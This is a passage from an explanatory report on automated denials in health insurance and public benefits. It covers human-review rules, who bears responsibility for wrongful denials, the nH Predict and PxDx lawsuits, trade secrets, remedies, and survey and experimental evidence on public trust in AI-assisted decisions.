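European regulators' guidance supports the first answer in the last row. It requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The second answer is harder to assess. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court considered how strongly the lender relied on the score, but a careful reviewer who nearly always agrees with a score may rely on it heavily or may have reached the same answer independently.

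A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence of a violation. If software recommends 1,000 denials and is wrong about ten, perfect reviewers would agree with it 99% of the time, compared with 100% for reviewers who signed every denial. The difference is only ten cases, but the law is meant to protect the patients in those cases.

Texas's wording avoids the argument over "solely", since software may not make a denial even in part. It still allows administrative uses, and the line between an administrative use and partly making a denial is unclear. A program that puts a file in a queue labeled "likely does not meet criteria" has arguably made part of the denial, but the insurer could call this sorting an administrative use.

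Utah's standard comes closest to addressing the real problem, because a doctor who merely copies the software's recommendation has not used independent judgment. Proving that a doctor did this would require records of which pages the doctor opened, how long the review lasted, what the software recommended and whether the doctor had recorded a view before seeing the recommendation. Without such records, an insurer can say that its doctors agreed with the software on the merits, and a regulator would have little evidence to dispute it.

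## Who is held responsible for a wrongful denial

At least four parties could be held responsible for a wrongful denial, and each can plausibly blame another. When a doctor signs a denial without reading the file, for example, the doctor may be at fault, but so may the manager who set the pace of reviews or the company that supplied the program.

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
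| Vendor | The program and the data behind it | The operator, for relying on the output too heavily |
| Operator | The choice of program, staffing and targets | The vendor for a faulty product, or the reviewer who signed |
| Reviewing professional | The final signature | The software's advice and the operator's time limits |
| Supervising agency | The rules and inspections | The operator, for breaking the rules |

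In the lawsuits over naviHealth's forecasting program nH Predict, UnitedHealth and Humana argued that the patients should have sued the US health secretary, who oversees Medicare. The US District Courts for the District of Minnesota (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025) and the Western District of Kentucky (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025) rejected the argument. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, the vendor and the contractor that formally denies the bill could also blame each other.

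### Many hands and crumple zones

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when nobody is trying to avoid it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding anyone who is responsible for a result when many people contributed to the decision. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). In a system like MiDAS, Michigan's program for detecting unemployment fraud, one person might write the rule that compares wages, another might approve the ten-day deadline for replies, and a third might decide that no employee needs to check the result, all without intending to accuse thousands of innocent people.

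Thompson proposed judging people by their own contributions instead of dividing a fixed amount of blame among them. By that standard, the official who approved the deadline is responsible however many colleagues were involved, because the official could foresee that people who had stopped claiming benefits would not log in. Nissenbaum, who was also concerned with compensation, argued for strict liability, under which the producer of faulty software pays for the harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Victims would then have less to prove, but a vendor might have to pay for harm that an operator could have prevented.

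*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Cigna's medical directors, who signed the PxDx denials, could be in this position.

However, plaintiffs in the US have rarely sued the doctor closest to the decision. None of the 31 legal cases and reported harms that Mansi and Riedl reviewed involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with an AI tool. Employers can still punish staff without a lawsuit. The person closest to the decision is also sometimes at fault. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows they have not read the files, even if a manager set the pace.

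In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias suggested that nobody may be responsible when a program learns to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Access decisions seldom fit this description. People wrote the rules that PxDx and MiDAS followed. An insurer that uses a forecast knows that some patients will need more care than predicted, even if it cannot tell which ones, so it can fairly be expected to look for them.

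Mansi and Riedl favor sharing legal liability among the people and companies that shape how a tool affects patients. To divide liability fairly, a court needs evidence of what each of them did, which plaintiffs can spend years obtaining.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the insurance industry.

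The families of Lokken and another patient who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth on November 14, 2023. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* reported two days later that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. More patients joined the suit later.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. They also allege that the company answers successful appeals with new denials, and pays the few claims that reach the last stages of appeal so that no case gets to court.

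UnitedHealth disputes this. Its subsidiary Optum, which includes naviHealth, told Becker's that physicians decide whether care is medically necessary (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth and let the other two proceed. The five included those that accused UnitedHealth of handling insurance claims unreasonably or in bad faith. To rule on UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss the case, Tunheim had to assume that the allegations were true and decide only whether the law allowed the claims. He dismissed the five because federal Medicare law overrides state law on subjects that Medicare's own standards cover, and those standards already govern how plans make coverage decisions.

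The other two claims were for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can compare that promise with what the company did, without deciding what care anyone needed.

The surviving case is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns whether staff and doctors really made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win or lose regardless of whether the denials were medically correct. An insurer might avoid a similar lawsuit by rewording its plan documents.

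**March 2026: UnitedHealth must produce documents.** The company had asked to begin with a limited question, whether anyone had used nH Predict instead of doctors in the plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. On March 9, 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over:

- policies on post-acute care claims, with some records going back to January 2017
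- documents that analyze or discuss nH Predict
- records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth
- pay and performance records for medical directors and care coordinators
- the names of the members of its internal AI review board
- the names of staff involved in denials for 300 members

The court did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, the medical guidelines behind it or all employee disciplinary records, Becker's reports.

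UnitedHealth had objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. The court wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare staff incentives and denials before and after that date. It cited the Senate investigators' finding that the company's post-acute denial rate had more than doubled. That finding gave the court a reason to order disclosure, but it did not establish that the software caused the increase. ArentFox Schiff notes that the documents will not be public.

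In September 2026, the parties disputed damages. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for insurance because they paid for decisions by doctors and did not get them. This theory could cover members who never appealed a denial or never received one. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth raised this defense too late. It also cites an earlier case in which the doctrine did not apply because the defendant had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator.

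On September 1, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add the defense, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification, which would let them represent other members. The court expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Elkins has since told the parties to propose extensions, so these dates may move later. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided any member's claim.

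### Finishing the appeals first

Courts usually require people to complete an agency's own appeals before they sue, a rule called exhaustion of administrative remedies. The rule gives the agency a chance to correct its mistakes and creates a record for the judge. None of the patients suing UnitedHealth had finished the required appeals, which were two rounds with an independent reviewer, a hearing before a federal administrative judge and an appeal to the Medicare Appeals Council.

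Tunheim held that the requirement applied because every claim began with a denial of benefits, but he waived it for two reasons. First, patients whose coverage ends often have to pay for care themselves or go without, and a later payment cannot undo an injury or a death. Second, if UnitedHealth does issue new denials and pay late-stage claims, patients would find it almost impossible to complete the process.

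Humana members sued in Kentucky in December 2023 over the same program. In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings also let their case continue, but for partly different reasons. The members say they paid for individual assessments by medical professionals but were assessed by AI. Jennings held that they could prove most of their claims without showing that any denial was wrong, so they did not have to appeal the denials before suing on those claims.

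Jennings waived the requirement for any claims that did depend on a denial. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, alleges that Humana denied the same care seven times within 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. Like Tunheim, Jennings assumed the allegations were true.

Humana members can pursue claims for breach of contract, breach of good faith, fraud and unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Judge Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth. The two courts are in different federal circuits, and neither has to follow the other.

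Humana denies that nH Predict made adverse decisions and objects to a class action, according to the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025). In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the members until October 15, 2026 to request class certification, with written arguments continuing until April 2027.

The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx program involves ERISA, the federal law on employer health plans, which usually requires members to finish the plan's internal appeals before suing. A court can excuse them if an appeal would be futile. In March 2025, Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let part of the case proceed. The members argue that their plans promised a medical director's decision on whether care was necessary, and that they did not get one under PxDx. They had until October 15, 2026 to request class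 certification, and Cigna has until December 23 to respond, according to the court's *Minute Order* (2026).

People who sue state officials under federal civil rights law generally do not have to complete the state's appeals first. This makes it easier to challenge a whole benefits system, as the plaintiffs did in Tennessee and Missouri.

### Claims administrators and software vendors

A government agency can sue on behalf of many people, including those who never appealed. In 2023 the US Labor Department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that processes claims for employers' self-funded plans. The department accused UMR of denying emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes, without considering the patients' symptoms. It also accused UMR of denying urine drug tests in bulk without checking whether they were medically necessary. UMR settled by setting up a compensation fund, so the allegations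 never went to trial.

The employers funded these plans, but the department took action against the company that handled the claims. Under ERISA, a company with discretion over members' claims can owe them legal duties even if its contract describes it as only a service provider.

Companies that only supply software are harder to hold liable. People accused of fraud through MiDAS sued state officials and companies that had worked on the system. They sued under a civil rights law that mainly covers people acting for a government. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled for the remaining defendants. The state paid the $20 million settlement for victims.

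When several companies contribute to a system, a falsely accused person who sues has to show which part caused the accusation. Each company can also say that it built what the agency ordered. This is less of a problem for the UnitedHealth plaintiffs, because they sued both UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. Humana's members sued only Humana, which used naviHealth as an outside contractor.

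### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable business information that a company keeps confidential. A vendor may treat its program as a trade secret out of fear that competitors will copy it or that applicants will learn how to cheat it. But a person who cannot examine the program's formula may be unable to show that it is wrong.

Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some of them asked why their budgets had fallen, the state said the formula was a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose it, and the plaintiffs' experts found serious flaws in the data and statistics behind it. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's way of setting budgets violated due process.

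Courts can protect legitimate secrets by letting only the lawyers and their experts see the evidence. This helps the people in the lawsuit, but someone with a similar denial elsewhere learns nothing from it.

Company records can be more useful evidence than source code. nH Predict's code could show how the program arrives at an estimate of 17 days of care, but not whether a case manager was free to approve a 25-day stay. The pay records and internal messages that UnitedHealth must produce are more likely to show that.

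### Do people win more often when they see the evidence?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compares 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. The cases cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. To find the cases, Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' published actions, news investigations and advocacy groups' lists.

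Stewart sorted the cases by how much evidence the challengers had obtained about the system. Challengers with full access had the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. Those with partial access had outputs or could infer patterns from overall data. Success meant a judgment, court order or regulator's finding in the challengers' favor, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

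| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full access to evidence about the algorithm succeeded slightly less often than those with partial access, because of six failed lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes those losses to US law, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. The only challenge that succeeded without access was the one against California's mass freeze of unemployment claims. Stewart attributes the reversal of the freeze to public and political pressure.

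A good explanation did not make up for a lack of access to evidence. Challengers lost all four cases in which the organization gave a detailed explanation but they had no access to evidence. When they did have access, they succeeded about equally often whether the organization had explained its decision well, partly or not at all.

The association may not be causal, as Stewart acknowledges. A strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure and then win on its merits. Lawyers often decline cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never sue. Others obtain the evidence, find nothing wrong and drop the case. Who brings the case also matters. Government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had access in all 85 of their resolved cases, but they also had more money and expertise.

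The coding could exaggerate the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim remained general. Specific claims are stronger, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same result on access in 47. This shows consistency, but another researcher might have applied the definitions differently.

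The group without access is also very small, with 11 resolved cases (13 in another of the paper's tables). Even if those 11 were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as about 40%.

Stewart bases the proposed remedy on fairness, so it does not depend on proving that access causes success. People would have a right to test the system that refused them by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. For example, if a patient's record listed a spouse who had died, the patient's daughter could change "lives with spouse" to "lives alone" in a forecasting program and see whether the predicted stay rose from 17 days to 25. She would have found the error and measured its effect without seeing the code.

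Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests so that people could not map the whole system. A company could cheat by making the program behave differently during tests, so regulators would need to run surprise checks. The tests would also not reveal whether a manager had pressured staff to follow the forecast.

### What each remedy can repair

| Remedy | Example | Does it reach people who never appealed? |
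|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Michigan refunded about $21 million after MiDAS | Yes, if the operator finds them in its own records |
| Damages | Australia paid A$112 million in compensation over Robodebt | Yes, if the class or settlement includes them |
| Court-ordered redesign | After the ruling against TennCare, the two sides had to negotiate a remedy | Yes, for later decisions, but it may not restore past losses |
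| Shutdown | A judge barred Arkansas's home care formula | Yes, for later decisions, but the replacement may have its own faults |
| Fine | The Dutch tax authority had to pay €2.75 million | Not directly, because the money does not go to them |

Repayment works best when the operator took money or refused to pay a bill, because its records show who is owed and how much. If the operator makes people apply for a refund, it will miss many who never appealed, since they may not know the denial was wrong. Someone who went without treatment has no bill to refund.

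Damages can compensate for pain or lost health, but each person's loss is different and has to be proved. The overpayment theory in the UnitedHealth and Humana cases avoids the need for individual proof by treating every member as a buyer who received less than the insurer promised. If a court found that each member had overpaid by $5 a month, a family that had spent $10,000 on nursing care after a denial would receive $60 for a year's coverage, the same as a healthy member. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth have also proposed other damages for its alleged breaches of contract, and these could reflect such losses better.

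Redesigning or shutting down a system that is still in use can prevent more harm than either kind of payment. In Arkansas, it might help someone who has never heard of the lawsuit but whose hours the formula would have cut the following year.

Fines can deter a private company if they exceed what it saves through wrongful denials. They deter public agencies less, because agencies pay them with taxpayers' money. The Dutch fine only moved money between parts of the state, and the families' compensation came from a separate program.

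## Whether people trust automated access decisions

After a court orders an agency to fix its software, whether people apply again depends partly on trust. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (Sagona, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as relying on others in the expectation that they will act competently and in good faith. Trustworthiness is whether those others deserve that trust. How much people trust a system is therefore not evidence of whether it works. For example, a woman whose food aid arrives in a day may trust a program that wrongly refuses one in five of her neighbors, while a man who once lost benefits through a software error may distrust an accurate replacement.

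### What people told pollsters

YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance* and a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) asked about AI directly. Polls by KFF (2025) and KFF (2026) asked about denials without mentioning AI.

| Survey | Who answered (all US) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | 1,181 insured adults | Trust in AI to evaluate and approve claims | 30% trust it, 55% distrust it |
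| AMA, December 2025 | 1,000 practicing doctors | Concern that AI may further increase denial rates | About 60% concerned |
| KFF, July 2025 | 1,283 adults | Delays and denials by health insurance companies | 73% called them "a major problem" |
| KFF, January 2026 | 1,426 adults | Whether an insurer had denied coverage for care a doctor prescribed in the past two years | 33% of insured adults said yes |

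The results depend on what each survey asked. In July 2025, KFF reported that only 22% of insured adults had a recent denial, probably because it counted only those who said they had needed prior authorization. YouGov did not ask whether people trusted an insurer's staff to evaluate claims, so the 55% who distrust AI may not prefer staff.

Much of the distrust seems to be directed at insurers. Nearly three-quarters of adults objected to delays and denials in a poll that did not mention software, and Sagona and colleagues report that insurers tie with drug companies among the least trusted healthcare institutions. Patients are more positive about AI in hospitals. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries and reports that 57.6% viewed AI in healthcare positively. The two groups answered different questions,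 so this comparison is only suggestive.

Americans also seem to be growing more reluctant about AI itself. In a poll of 1,007 adults by the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional.

People can both want automation and fear it. Zyter, the vendor for the WISeR pilot in Arizona, commissioned a survey of 600 insured adults. According to Zyter|TruCare's *Consumers See Both Promise and Risk for AI in Health Insurance*, 67% worried that AI could deny care unfairly and 65% wanted health plans to use it for claims or prior authorization, so at least 32% must have given both answers.

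Doctors distrust the human reviewers too. Only 24% told the AMA that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently review denials. The share worried about AI was almost the same a year earlier, at 61%, according to AMA's *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials*. Only a third of doctors expected insurers' 2025 pledge to ease prior authorization to make a meaningful difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth* reports that insurers' trade groups said in April 2026 that prior authorizations had fallen by 11% under the pledge. Doctors may be slow to notice an improvement, or insurers may have dropped requirements that rarely led to denials. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization.

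Cigna's chief executive told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Even if everyone believed that, it would do little for people who object to the denials themselves, whether or not AI was involved.

### Trading accuracy for speed

Experiments can separate influences that polls mix together. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people in the US and the UK whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program handle a benefit claim. The program was up to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected more people.

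On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week of waiting saved, and Britons accepted five points more. If those points are a share of all applicants, a program that saves 1,000 Americans a week each could wrongly refuse 24 more of them, or one for about every 42 weeks saved.

British participants slightly preferred public servants to the program when both were equally fast and accurate. Their average answer was 45.4 on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

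Benefit claimants were about six points less willing than others to let the program decide, in both countries. The gap was small, but it ran in the same direction for every combination of speed and accuracy. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In a third experiment, with 800 Americans, claimants cared nearly as much as others about accuracy but only about half as much about speed. An agency that polls the general public will therefore mostly hear from people who don't depend on the benefit and who value speed more than claimants do.

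### Who decides, and whether people can appeal

The most detailed comparison of safeguards comes from hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each, every time between two screening systems with randomly varied features.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
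|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A person makes the final decision, with AI screening or advice, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A person will review a rejection on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

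Adding a person raised approval about as much as removing two-thirds of the errors. But job seekers' approval was only three points higher when a person decided every case with suggestions from the AI than when the AI rejected some applicants first and a person saw only the rest. The second arrangement is less safe because nobody reviews the AI's rejections, which might be wrong, yet an operator using it could still win most of the approval that comes with human involvement.

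These effects may differ in size for benefits decisions, because someone refused food aid usually has no other agency to try, while a rejected job seeker can apply elsewhere.

The evidence on appeals is conflicting. Dong and colleagues told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed this, but their preferences did not change significantly. The job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, which may have made the difference more noticeable.

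A warning that people cannot challenge a decision has a much stronger effect. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the text described AI handling routine tasks well, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. The average feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale.

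When the text added that people might be unable to contest the AI's decisions, participants' feeling of lost control reached 5.36, and their trust in government fell below its level for human decisions. Warnings about opaque decisions and dependence on AI had similar effects. After each warning, about two-thirds or more of participants wanted the state to use less AI. The description of human officials included no similar warning, although an office run by people can be just as hard to challenge, as callers in Missouri found. Some of the drop in trust may therefore be a reaction to bad news about any agency.

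Other research does not show a general preference for people over machines. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier studies, found inconsistent results. In one study of university admissions, participants judged an algorithm fairer than human decision-makers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found in a loan experiment that human oversight did not affect perceived fairness, but that participants valued explanations and a way to contest the decision.

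### Procedural justice and the well-explained mistake

People judge a decision partly by the fairness of the process behind it, which psychologists call procedural justice. Wang and colleagues review the classic studies. In 1977, Robert Folger found that giving people a say reduced their sense of injustice even when it did not improve the result. In 1990, Allan Lind and colleagues found that people saw a decision as fairer when they had a say, even if they had it too late to change anything.

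The two main explanations for why people value a fair process are that it corrects mistakes and that it treats them with respect. If correction were the only reason, people should value an appeal more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this and found that job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. That fits the respect explanation, but participants may also have doubted that an appeal would work with an employer that made so many mistakes.

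How fair people consider an automated decision still depends partly on the result. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), online workers learned whether an algorithm had passed or failed them for a special qualification. They rated it fairer when it passed them, and this affected their ratings more than learning that it was biased against some groups. According to a 1996 review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld, how a decision is made tends to matter most to people who get bad news. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research in which people considered an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker heard it.

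A considerate, well-reasoned letter might therefore make a wrongful denial easier to accept. These experiments did not test that directly, because participants were not told that their own refusal was a mistake. But job seekers valued an explanation about equally at every error rate, which suggests that explanations can increase approval of inaccurate systems too.

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 patients (the figures are invented). If the denial letter is curt, 100 of them appeal and 80 win, but if it is reassuring, only 50 appeal and 40 win. Patients may rate the reassuring letter more highly, but it leaves 40 more of them without care they were entitled to. An operator should judge its letters by how many wrongly denied people get their denials corrected, because satisfaction scores could favor the more harmful letter.

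### What people do after a denial

A denial can affect a person's other care. Of people whose insurer refused to pay for treatment they had already received, 30% told the Commonwealth Fund that the denial delayed their care, and 43% were still paying off the resulting debt. Some people in the Fund's focus groups had postponed checkups or stopped seeking help for a continuing problem. Mary, a woman in her 20s, did not want to return to her doctor "with the very high chance [care] gets denied again".

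A denial can also damage trust in doctors, hospitals and the government. Nearly nine in ten people blamed the insurer for the denial, but some blamed their doctor or hospital, and more than one in five blamed the government. Some focus group members said they had lost all trust in a doctor or insurer, particularly when someone had assured them the care was covered.

In KFF's January 2026 poll, a third of people who had experienced a denial or delay reported a "major negative impact" on their mental health, and a quarter reported one on their physical health. In the AMA survey, 79% of doctors said that patients abandon treatment because of authorization problems, but this doesn't show what share of patients do so. All these figures include both correct and wrongful denials, and decisions by both software and people.

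The evidence on public benefits is less direct. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky Fink et al., 2026) surveyed 11,164 people in four studies. Among those with low incomes, willingness to apply for benefits was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in stigma. A false fraud accusation could plausibly add to that stigma, but the researchers did not measure the effect of accusations. Dong and colleagues warn that fear of a false accusation may keep people from applying, and cite research showing that people who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in AI at other agencies.

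The effect of a real scandal on confidence in government is harder to isolate. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair during the pandemic, so national polls taken before and after the resignation would reflect reactions to both the scandal and the pandemic. A better study would compare accused parents with similar parents whom the tax authority did not accuse, and check whether the accused parents later avoided claiming benefits they qualified for.

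### What would justify trust

Speed, a doctor's signature and a courteous letter can raise trust without making a decision more accurate. Sagona and colleagues argue that trustworthiness requires competence, honesty and concern for the person who relies on the system. They compare medical AI to the painkiller acetaminophen, which people trust although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Decades of use, clinical trials and regulation have given it a good record.

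Use alone cannot establish such a record for an access system, because many wrongful denials go unnoticed, whereas a patient can tell when a painkiller fails. Evidence of competence therefore has to come from independent audits with published results. Evidence of honesty would include the operator reporting faults before a lawsuit or journalist exposed them. Evidence of concern would include the operator then finding and repaying everyone affected, and not paying its reviewers or vendors more when they refuse people.

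Software could in principle earn more trust than a large human staff. Caputo points out that correcting one biased official's decision on appeal does little to improve the decisions of thousands of others, whereas a court-ordered correction to an algorithm applies to every later case. A bad update also affects every later case, so an operator needs to test each new version before assuming it is as reliable as the old one.

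People respond to evidence of accuracy when they have it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, job seekers gave a system's error rate as much weight as having a human decision-maker. They could do so only because the researchers showed them each system's error rate, information that patients and benefit applicants almost never see.
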